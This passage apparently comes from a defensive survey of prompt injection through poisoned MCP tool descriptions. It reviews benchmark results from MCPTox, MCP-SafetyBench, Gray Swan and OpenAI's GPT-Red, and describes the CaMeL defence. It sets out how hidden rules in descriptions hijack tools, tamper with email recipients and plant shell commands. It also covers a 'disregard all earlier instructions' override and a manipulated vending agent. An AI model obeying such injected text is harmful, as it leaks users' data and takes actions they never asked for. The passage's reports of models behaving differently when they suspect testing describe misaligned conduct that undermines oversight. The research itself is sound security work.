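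Popularity is a weak substitute for these checks. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses and found almost no correlation between the number of findings and the number of stars a project received from GitHub users. Servers with silent changes between versions had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding. This doesn't show that the changes were malicious, since the scanner mostly flagged servers that accepted network connections without checking who was connecting. Only 56 percent of the findings Kraishan checked by hand were real.

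None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, so nobody can use it to look up what a tool's description was last month. If the registry kept a fingerprint of each version's tool definitions, a client could check that it had received the same text as everyone else. This would expose a server that showed a hostile description only to selected users. The check would have to allow for legitimate differences, since the specification lets a server offer different tools to users with different permissions.

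## The MCPTox benchmark of poisoned descriptions

The calculator and WhatsApp experiments showed that a poisoned description can work, but each consisted of only a few runs in one client. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often poisoned descriptions work by running more than 1,300 attacks on 16 language models. They posted a preprint in August 2025 and published the paper in March 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference.

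### How the tests were built

MCPTox uses 353 tools from 45 MCP servers in real use, whereas earlier benchmarks such as AgentDojo simulate their tools. The researchers wrote templates for three kinds of attack, then had a language model generate the cases from a few examples. In each test, the model receives the definitions of a server's real tools and one poisoned tool, along with a harmless request from a user.

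MCPTox counts an attack as successful if the model uses one of the legitimate tools to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description. The model never calls the poisoned tool in a successful attack, so that tool needs no working code. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that this scoring counts the calls a model writes and doesn't measure the damage that follows.

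A weather tool could carry out all three kinds of attack. In the simplest, the user asks for a forecast, and the weather tool's description contains a rule that the model must first open a certain private file, supposedly to check the settings. The model then opens the file with the file server's tool. Wang and colleagues call this function hijacking with an explicit trigger, because a request for the tool's advertised service sets it off.

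In the other two, the trigger is implicit, meaning the user's request has nothing to do with the weather. For example, the weather tool's description might contain a rule about what to do before opening any document. The user asks for a shopping list, and the model changes a security file instead. This is also function hijacking, because the model calls a function that nobody requested.

The remaining kind of attack is parameter tampering. For example, a rule in the weather tool's description can change the recipient of an email the user asked the assistant to send. Invariant Labs' email experiment on Cursor worked this way.

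Parameter tampering succeeded most often, in an average of 46.7 percent of tests, compared with 36.7 percent for function hijacking with an explicit trigger and 26.7 percent with an implicit one. Wang and colleagues suggest that parameter tampering is harder for a model to notice because the call is the one the user wanted and only one value in it is wrong.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The preprint gave 1,312 test cases, but its counts for the three kinds of attack added up to 1,497. The published version gives 1,348, while *MCP-ITP*, which shares two authors with MCPTox and uses the same data, gives 1,497. The preprint also gave both 10 and 11 as the number of risk categories, and the published abstract gives 10. In the published results, the model-by-model scores for explicit triggers average about 31 percent, not 36.7. These discrepancies don't change the order of the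 three attacks or the large differences between models, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

### Results for the models of 2025

The table shows some of the results. All these models were available in 2025, though several date from 2024 or earlier, and they now have successors.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% |
| Phi-4 | 70.2% |
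| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 14.9% |
| Mistral | 8.3% |

The average was 36.5 percent across 20 set-ups (the researchers tested four of the models both with and without reasoning). Each score combines three wordings of the attacks: a plain one, one with a tag before the instruction marking it as important, and one with a command before the instruction to disregard all earlier instructions. The tag and the command, which both come from older prompt injections, raised the average by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points.

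Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, as the tag reduced the success rate of parameter tampering against it from 47.7 to 6.4 percent. The model may have learned to distrust the tag, since Invariant Labs had used a similar one in its calculator demonstration. The command to disregard earlier instructions did not lower the success rate, which was 53.7 percent with that command.

### Models that misunderstood and models that refused

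A model can score low in the table without recognising or resisting the attack. To obey an implicit trigger, it has to remember a rule from one tool's description, notice that an unrelated request meets the rule's condition, and then alter a call to a different tool. A weak model can fail at any of these steps.

Wang and colleagues sorted the failed attacks by what the model did instead. In the largest group, the model ignored the poisoned description and carried on with the user's task. In 18.9 percent of failures, it called the poisoned tool itself, which they label "direct execution". Explicit refusals were rare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3 percent of tests.

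Direct execution suggests that the model noticed the poisoned tool but misread an instruction about another tool. Direct execution is also unsafe, because a real attacker's tool might do something harmful when called or keep whatever the model sends it.

The ignored attacks are harder to interpret, because the record looks the same whether a model didn't see how the rule applied to the request or saw through the trick and said nothing. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that the second happens. It followed nearly half of the plain tampering instructions, so it could understand them, but it stopped following most of them when the researchers added a tag. Since it almost never refused openly, it was presumably ignoring many instructions it could carry out.

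### Why ordinary injections failed in a description

Wang and colleagues also tested whether they needed new attacks. They took hostile instructions from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that places them in tool outputs, and put them in tool descriptions given to Qwen3-8b. When the model reasoned before answering, the InjecAgent attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 41.8 percent for MCPTox's own attacks. When it didn't, the InjecAgent attacks never succeeded, while MCPTox's succeeded 14.0 percent of the time.

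The researchers suggest that the model mostly ignored the transplanted instructions because they were less prominent and had no trigger. An instruction in a tool output reaches the model in the middle of a task, as the newest text in its context. In a tool description, the same instruction is one piece of text among many, and nothing specifies when it applies. By contrast, the false rule in Invariant Labs' experiment applied whenever the assistant sent an email.

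This comparison used one small model, and other models might react differently. But it shows how a developer who tests an assistant only with injections written for tool outputs could find almost no successful attacks through descriptions and wrongly conclude that descriptions are safe.

### The claim that capable models are more vulnerable

MCPTox is also known for claiming that more capable models are often more susceptible because they are better at following instructions. The best evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of open models. Users can switch its reasoning mode on or off, and when it is on, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table gives attack success rates for the four sizes tested.

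| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-14b | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 58.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-235b | 50.6% | 17.2% |

Reasoning made all of them more vulnerable, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Each row compares the same model with and without reasoning, so differences in training can't explain the gap.

*MCP-ITP* breaks down the outcomes for 548 MCPTox cases with implicit triggers. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32b obeyed the poisoned description in 9.5 percent of cases and ignored it in 71.5 percent. The attack also failed in the other 19.0 percent, where the model called the poisoned tool itself. With reasoning, the model obeyed the description in 45.1 percent of cases, ignored it in 46.3 percent and called the poisoned tool in 7.7 percent. Reasoning greatly increased successful attacks and reduced calls to the poisoned tool, as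 one would expect if the model had failed to understand the description's instructions without reasoning.

Model size has a less regular effect. Wang and colleagues note that Qwen3-32b was more vulnerable than Qwen3-8b, but the 14b version was less vulnerable than the 8b, and the largest version was less vulnerable than the 32b. Attacks succeeded 70.2 percent of the time against Phi-4 and 27.1 percent of the time against Qwen3-14b with reasoning, though the two models have about the same number of parameters.

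The weak models' scores are also in some doubt. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the oldest models in the test, obeyed 14.9 percent of MCPTox attacks and never more than 32 percent for any combination of attack and wording, but *MCP-ITP* reports 48.2 percent for it on the 548 cases. *MCP-ITP* leaves invalid responses out of its calculation, which might explain some of the difference. The two papers give much closer figures for most other models.

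*When the Manual Lies* (2026), another benchmark of poisoned descriptions, supports the claim and calls it a "Paradox of Capability". The five most capable models it tested carried out the attack more than 89 percent of the time, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, close to 100 percent. Some weaker models "failed safely" because they couldn't follow an attack that took several steps. A capable model that can follow the steps doesn't have to obey them, because a developer can also train it to recognise such instructions.

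Comparisons of older and newer models suggest that such training has some effect. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested hostile tools on websites against two models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Five of the attacks depended on how the attacker worded the tool's description. On the newer models, the average success rate was 13 to 18 percentage points lower for three of these attacks and unchanged for the other two, one of which failed on every model. Two attacks that needed only the hostile tool to be present still succeeded 94 and 100 percent of the time on the newer models.

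### Longer tasks on working servers

An MCPTox test ends when the model has written a call. In *MCP-SafetyBench*, Zong, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave assistants whole tasks that took several steps on real servers, such as finding a route, analysing a company's finances or managing a code repository. Each of the 245 tasks contained one attack. One automatic check determined whether the assistant had completed the task, and a separate one whether the attacker had achieved the intended result.

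The 13 models all date from 2024 and 2025. Attack success rates ranged from 29.8 percent for Qwen3-235B to 48.2 percent for o4-mini. These totals can't be compared with MCPTox's because they cover 20 types of attack, some of which don't involve tool descriptions. In one of these, the attacker alters the user's request inside the application.

Success rates varied widely among the attack types that do use descriptions. Descriptions that redirected the model to another, often more powerful tool succeeded 70.6 percent of the time, though this figure is approximate because the percentages imply that only 11 tasks tested redirection. The other five kinds of tool poisoning, which included planting shell commands and unsafe web addresses, averaged 19.05 percent. The type closest to MCPTox's implicit triggers, which Zong and colleagues call tool shadowing, succeeded about a third of the time. In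 tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the model uses another.

Individual models also had weaknesses that an average does not show. Shell commands planted in descriptions succeeded in 84 percent of tests against o4-mini but only 3 percent against Claude 4.0 Sonnet. Zong and colleagues call the defences of ten of the 13 models "spiky", meaning strong against some attacks and weak against others.

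A safety prompt added to the user's request told the model to stop when something looked dangerous. With it, overall attack success fell only from 39.9 to 38.7 percent, which could be chance. The prompt helped against openly malicious requests, such as those to run harmful code, but it made attacks slightly more successful when they used tools with misleadingly similar names or persuasive descriptions. These tools contain nothing that looks dangerous, so a general warning gives the model little to act on.

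Zong and colleagues report a trade-off between usefulness and safety. Models that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks, with a correlation of −0.572 between the two rates. But the researchers measured task completion during the attacks. A model that stops when it notices an attack resists the attack but fails the task, so its caution can look like a lack of ability.

They also measured how many tasks the models completed without any attack, and the results cast doubt on the claim that better performance brings more risk. GPT-5 did best by a wide margin, completing 45.9 percent, yet its attack success rate of 37.6 percent was slightly below average. o4-mini had the highest attack success rate but completed only 27.3 percent. Across the eight models with the best scores on clean tasks, the correlation between ability and attack success is about −0.35, so the more capable models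 were if anything a little less vulnerable, though eight models are too few to establish a trend.

Reasoning made no significant difference in this benchmark either. This conflicts less with the Qwen3 results than it seems to, because Zong and colleagues compared different models, and each developer's training could hide the effect of reasoning. They also ran every model in a set-up called ReAct, which has the model write down its reasoning between calls, so even the "non-reasoning" models were reasoning to some extent.

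### Eighteen models in twelve frameworks

Shaikh and Montaruli included more recent models and let the tools actually run. In July 2026 they tested 18 models with 45 attacks in 12 set-ups. Eleven set-ups each used a different framework, such as LangChain, which is ready-made code for connecting a model to tools. The twelfth called the model without a framework.

In each test, the assistant had five legitimate tools for handling files and sending web requests, and was also connected to a hostile server. The researchers planted a secret in a file and set up a web server to stand in for the attacker's, so they could see what it received. Most attacks used tool descriptions, but some used other fields or tool outputs.

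Attacks succeeded in 2,113 tests, or 22.9 percent. The planted secret reached the attacker's web server in 255 of these, and in another 487 the assistant contacted that server without delivering the secret. In most of the rest, the assistant called tools on the hostile server, which recorded the call but sent nothing further. Real tools could have passed on the data, so more than 255 attacks could have ended in theft.

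The table shows selected models.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable. The three newest Claude models stayed below 2 percent, while two models from the previous generation were above 12 percent. Mistral's newer, larger model, however, obeyed about twice as many attacks as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that how much a provider invests in training against such attacks probably matters more than a model's size or age, but they warn that better instruction-following could make models more susceptible. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), a paper on defences from the same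 month, still cites MCPTox's finding that stronger models are often easier to exploit.

The two positions are compatible if ability and training have separate effects. A model needs a certain amount of ability before a complicated description can mislead it, which explains the Qwen3 results. Above that level, training determines whether it follows the description. The refusals support this. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 223 of 530 tests, citing the poisoned description as the reason, so it had clearly identified the description's purpose. In MCPTox, every model refused in fewer than 3 percent of tests.

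However, a model can still obey an attack that it recognises. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed in ten tests, and in four of those it identified the text as a prompt injection before making the call.

A low rate can still be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed 70.9 percent of attacks in MCPTox but only 3.6 percent in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, which used different attacks and required the model to operate working tools. Its rate was also identical in nine of the frameworks, whereas Llama 4 Maverick's varied by 36.5 percentage points. That would make sense if DeepSeek-R1 rarely managed to call any tool in those frameworks. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how many tasks the models completed without an attack, so their data can't confirm this.

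They also note as a limitation that all the attacks derive from published techniques, so a model may have been trained on similar ones. The best scores, such as the 0.4 percent for Claude Fable 5, therefore apply to these 45 attacks and may not hold for new ones. Inspect Evals' *MCPTox*, listed in a collection of tests maintained by the UK's AI Security Institute, lets anyone run the older benchmark on a new model, but its cases have also been public for some time. Developers' own tests of 2026 models are a separate case, and some of those tests use attackers who adapt.

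An attack's success also depended on how it was written. Descriptions that switched to Chinese or German and presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66 percent of the time. Text hidden with unusual Unicode characters, a method similar to Rashidi's, failed in all 209 tests.

The choice of framework made much less difference than the choice of model. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent, and none of the frameworks checked descriptions for hostile text. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6 percent, because it happens to reject a tool whose name duplicates another's, which blocked attacks that reused a legitimate name. AG2's rate was 4.6 percent because it rarely completed the calls that would have sent data out. The highest rate was 34.4 percent, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that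 this bypasses training based on the usual format.

The researchers also built a simple scanner of the kind a framework could include. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and flagged nine of 125 ordinary descriptions, six of them because they legitimately referred to another tool from the same server. A framework could run such a check when it loads the tools, with almost no overhead, but more than half of the attacks would still get through.

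Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, all of which rejected them and didn't accept responsibility for the problem. LangChain replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The maintainers of an MCP software kit said that the application should review tool calls. Microsoft said that its documentation already described MCP servers as trusted, and that an attacker would have to control one first. That is true, but an attacker can meet that condition by getting a user to install the attacker's own weather server.

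## How well current models resist hidden instructions

Shaikh and Montaruli used published attacks, which developers may have trained their models to recognise. Developers also run their own tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of 2.0 percent for an attacker with 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2 percent for Opus 5 and 0.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

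### A benchmark built from attacks that had worked

These figures come from the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Anthropic and other developers built with the security company Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In each of its 28 scenarios, an assistant reads an attacker's text while writing code, operating a computer or calling tools. The attacker wants the assistant to do something the user can't undo, such as leak private data, delete files or make a payment. An attack succeeds when the model follows the hidden instruction as if the user had given it.

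People wrote the attacks in the benchmark, which builds on a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). There, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts (about 3 percent) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the benchmark, participants attacked models in the 28 new scenarios. Anthropic says it then removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well from one model to another.

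A test is harder when it includes only strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single "very strong" attack got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases. That is nine times the success rate of attacks on the model in the competition, which also counted clumsy attempts.

But the attacks were several months old when Opus 5 came out, and nobody had adapted them to it. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The test also had only 28 scenarios. If Opus 5's 2.0 percent is an average over all of them, as seems likely, the drop from Opus 4.8's 5.5 percent is equivalent to about one scenario. A single scenario that Opus 4.8 nearly always failed and Opus 5 nearly always passed could therefore account for the whole improvement.

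The differences between companies are larger. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark did best, with a rate of 16.5 percent within 15 attempts. The rates for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were 20.0 percent for Sol (the most capable), 30.4 percent for Terra and 43.9 percent for Luna. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards, so this difference probably didn't favour Claude. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable with the rest because the competition that supplied the attacks included that model.

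### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic also ran three tests in which the attacker could refine the text. Two used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. It had practised on the same coding scenarios with earlier models, and directly on the computer-use test cases. The third test used attacks by professional testers in 129 browser environments, with ten attempts at each.

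The table shows results with no extra safeguards and with the model writing out its reasoning before acting. The first column gives the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and the others give the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
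| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

A model's result on one test is a poor guide to its result on another. Sonnet 5 did worst of the four models on the Gray Swan benchmark but best on the coding and browser tests. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but nearly a third of the attacks on it in the browser test succeeded.

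Reasoning had no consistent effect either. When Opus 4.8 reasoned first, attack success fell from 17.44 to 7.03 percent in coding but rose from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in the browser. In MCPTox, reasoning made every size of Qwen3 more vulnerable.

Anthropic's browser products always come with safeguards. The strongest set checks both incoming text and outgoing actions, and with it switched on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 environments. That is a very good result, but 129 environments are too few to rule out rare failures. If 2 percent of all such environments were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still have about a 7 percent chance of containing none of them.

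These tests give the attacker advantages that real attackers usually lack. Someone who hides instructions in a storm report doesn't know which assistant will read it or what other tools that assistant has, and can't make 200 attempts on the same user without risking discovery. But real attackers can also invent methods that no test has tried.

### What 15 attempts can and can't predict

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

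The formula also gives the chance of success per attempt when the chance over several attempts is known. A 2 percent chance over 15 attempts corresponds to p = 1 − 0.98^(1/15), or about 0.13 percent per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 200 attempts would have about a 24 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Real results don't follow the formula very well. The table compares what the formula predicts from several models' single-attempt rates with what testers measured. The February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's report on a test in which the model operated a graphical interface.

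| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

For Opus 4.6, the formula passes 78.6 percent after only eight attempts. The measured rate was no higher than that after 200.

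The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success because scenarios differ in difficulty. For example, if half of all attacks work in one scenario and none work in another, the average success rate is 25 percent, and the formula predicts a 94 percent chance of success within ten attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly succeed in the first scenario and never in the second, so the actual average is about 50 percent.

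In the computer-use test of Opus 5, all the successful attacks were in one of the 14 scenarios. Shade made 2,800 attempts, of which about 15, or 0.54 percent, succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, Shade would have broken about nine scenarios. Instead, it succeeded in about 7.5 percent of attempts in one scenario, and no attempt succeeded in the other 13. The 78.6 percent for Opus 4.6 also happens to equal 11 scenarios out of 14, which would fit a test in which Shade never succeeded in the other three.

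The formula can also be wrong in the other direction, because it assumes that the attacker doesn't improve between attempts. A person or program may learn from failures. In the results above, the differences between scenarios evidently had a larger effect than any such learning.

Users therefore can't learn much from an average about the risk with their own set of tools. Someone whose tools resemble the weak scenario faces a much higher risk than 0.54 percent, and someone else may face almost none. This difference matters less to an attacker who can reach many people. If 10,000 assistants read the same hostile storm report and 0.2 percent obey it on average, the attack will succeed against about 20 users, whether or not the failures cluster.

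### OpenAI's results

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the results that OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 system card in August. When GPT-Red posed as a user and tried to override the developer's instructions, it succeeded against Sol about 0.05 percent of the time. When it put its instructions in outside material, such as web pages, emails or tool responses, it succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna.

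These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's 2.0 percent because the scenarios, the attackers and the number of attempts all differed. A model's relative resistance can change a lot from one test to another. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna was the most resistant in OpenAI's test but by far the least resistant on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Sol.

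The next model did much better on OpenAI's test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. Attacks therefore succeeded 0.21 percent of the time, about one eighteenth of Sol's 3.77 percent rate. Resistance to direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions reached 99.99 percent. OpenAI has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time.

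Part of this gain may be specific to the test, because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to measure it. For its tests of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden help, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker kept out of training. It describes no such precaution for the internal injection tests. OpenAI also had Astra tested with Gray Swan, which provides an outside check.

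Newer models have followed, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but we can't assume that each is more resistant than the last. In the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted the models after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Jailbreaks differ from indirect injection, but both test whether a model keeps to its instructions under pressure.

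The same card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. This could inflate the results of any safety test, because a model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful than it is during ordinary work. Anthropic found that Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, though the reason was unclear.

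### Teaching a model whom to obey

Developers train models to follow an order of authority, often called an instruction hierarchy. Instructions from the company that built the application come first, and the user's come next. Text that a tool returns has no authority of its own, so the model should use it as information for the user's task.

Training consists largely of practice with cases where instructions in a tool's output conflict with the user's request. For example, a user might ask for a forecast, and the weather tool might return the temperature along with an instruction to open the user's bank account. The model earns a reward for reporting the temperature and leaving the account alone. It also needs practice with harmless cases, such as an error message requiring the date in another format. Otherwise it could earn a high score by ignoring everything a tool returns, which would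 make it useless as an assistant. OpenAI describes the aim for Astra as resisting malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks.

It is hard to find enough good attacks to train a model on. People write them slowly, and a model trained on the same few hundred may learn little more than to recognise their wording. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red to write attacks through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it made a defending model break a higher-priority instruction. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and continued the approach with Astra.

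OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of a Gray Swan test of indirect injection, with scenarios GPT-Red hadn't trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers.

GPT-Red also worked outside simulations, where the attacker knows less about the target. According to TechRepublic, it manipulated Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. Vendy cut its prices, put something worth over $100 on sale for 50 cents and cancelled an order that a different customer had placed. GPT-Red also attacked a version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex running the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The Hacker News (2026) reports that across ten new tasks, GPT-Red made Codex leak sensitive data more often than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI simply prompted it to attack.

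An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new kind of direct attack called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which imitates the reasoning that a model writes for itself. The attack worked more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is the clearest evidence that practice against an automated attacker helps, at least against the kinds of attack that the automated attacker has found. But "less than 10 percent" could still mean a rate far above Sol's average of 0.05 percent for direct attacks. An average over many weak methods can also hide an unusually effective one, which a real attacker would choose.

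The success of Fake Chain-of-Thought also fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer where text comes from partly from its style. Ranking sources by authority helps only if the model can identify the source of each piece of text. Training can make the model better at this, but an attacker may find a style that the training didn't cover.

Anthropic was similarly cautious when it released Opus 4.5. It called the model a major improvement but described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem".

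### Results for tool outputs, not tool descriptions

Anthropic defines prompt injection in its Opus 5 card as a malicious instruction "hidden in tool results". In its browser test, the attacks appeared in screenshots and in the text of web pages. OpenAI defines indirect attacks more broadly, as malicious instructions in third-party content, but the examples TechRepublic lists are all things an assistant reads during a task. Dziemian and colleagues describe attacks in emails, documents and code repositories. None of these sources mentions poisoned tool descriptions.

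The low rates are therefore good evidence that models resist hostile instructions in a storm report from a legitimate weather tool, but much weaker evidence that they resist a false rule for sending email in the tool's own description. A model that resists one attack may not resist the other. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, GPT-5 resisted false error messages far better than instructions in tool descriptions.

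The authority of a tool's description is also less clear. A model can learn not to follow instructions in a tool's output, but it is supposed to follow the description's instructions for using the tool. It therefore has to learn to follow a weather tool's description on what inputs to give the tool, but not on what to do with the user's email.

Some recent models seem to have learned to resist hidden instructions. Most of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks used tool descriptions, and the newest Claude models, including Opus 4.8, obeyed very few of them. But those attacks weren't revised when they failed. Single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded only 0.5 percent of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark, but 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded in Anthropic's browser test. Opus 4.8's low rate in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests is therefore not a reliable forecast of how it would do against someone who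 rewrote a tool's description until the attack worked.

Developers could test how well current models resist instructions hidden in a tool's description by giving Shade or GPT-Red control of that description. Reusing their existing attacks wouldn't be enough, because MCPTox found that instructions written for tool outputs almost never work in descriptions. The attacker would have to find instructions that do, such as a rule that takes effect when the user sends an email, or a plausible request for private data like those in ContextLeak.

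The position of the text also affects which safeguards apply. Anthropic describes one of its two layers of defence as probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. If the probes read nothing else, they would miss a poisoned tool description. The attack would then have to get past only the other layer, the automated check on tool calls, which could still stop an email to an attacker's address.

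## CaMeL and the separation of plans from untrusted text

Training and classifiers make a model less likely to follow hidden instructions, but the model still reads those instructions before it chooses its next tool call. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that determines which tool calls are possible before any tool output arrives. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a tag on a piece of data that records where the data came from and who may read it.

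CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. One language model, the planner, can call tools but never reads outside text. Another, the reader, reads outside text but can't call tools. The CaMeL paper calls them the privileged and the quarantined model. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw the paper found in his pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to send an email, but the reader has to find the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes could make the reader return the attacker's address instead.

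CaMeL therefore adds an interpreter, which is ordinary software, not a language model. The planner writes its plan as a program. The interpreter runs the program line by line, tracks the tags, and checks a set of rules before each tool call.

### A request for weather advice

Suppose the user has connected a weather tool and a bank tool, and asks what to wear in New York today. The planner receives this request and the tool definitions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form:

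```
forecast = get_weather(location="New York")
advice = ask_reader("What should someone wear in this weather?", forecast)
show_user(advice)
```

The interpreter calls the weather tool and stores the output under the name "forecast". The planner never receives this output. The reader receives it along with the question, and the interpreter shows the reader's answer to the user.

Suppose the weather service returns a false error like the one in Kosman's demonstration, but with a demand for the user's bank balance. In an ordinary assistant, the model that reads the error also chooses the next tool call. In CaMeL, only the reader processes the error. The error may mislead it, but the reader has no tools, and the interpreter just stores its output as "advice". The program has no line that calls the bank tool, and the weather service's response can't add one. Dongol reached the same conclusion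 with a machine-checked formal model of two-model agents, in which an injection cannot add any calls.

The attacker can still influence the answer, which might contain wrong advice or a request for the user to type in the balance. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the output it shows the user. Genuine error messages also become less useful, because the planner can't read the service's explanation of what went wrong.

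### The rule that protects the bank data

Some requests legitimately involve both tools. Suppose the user asks whether it will rain at the restaurant where they recently paid a deposit:

```
payments = get_transactions()
city = ask_reader("Which city is the restaurant in?", payments)
forecast = get_weather(location=city)
show_user(forecast)
```

An attacker who runs the weather service could send the user a small payment with an instruction in its reference line. If the reader follows it, it returns a list of the user's recent payments instead of a city. The program then runs exactly as the planner wrote it, but the location field contains bank data. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this, because the sequence of calls is correct.

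The tags do help. Suppose the bank data has a tag that lets only the user and the bank read it. Anything the program derives from that data, including "city", inherits the restriction. Before calling the weather tool, the interpreter applies a rule such as this one:

```
for each argument of get_weather:
    if the weather company is not a permitted reader:
        deny the call
```

The weather company isn't a permitted reader of the bank data, so the interpreter denies the call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's rules as small Python functions that receive the call, its arguments and their tags, and return a decision with a reason. No language model takes part in the decision, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the hidden instruction was. In the clothing example, "New York" came from the user's own request, so the rule would let it through.

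But the rule would also deny the restaurant request when there is no attack, because a genuine city name would have the same tag. The system could ask the user to approve an exception. This brings back the approval prompt, though the interpreter has the information to show the user which data would be sent and to whom.

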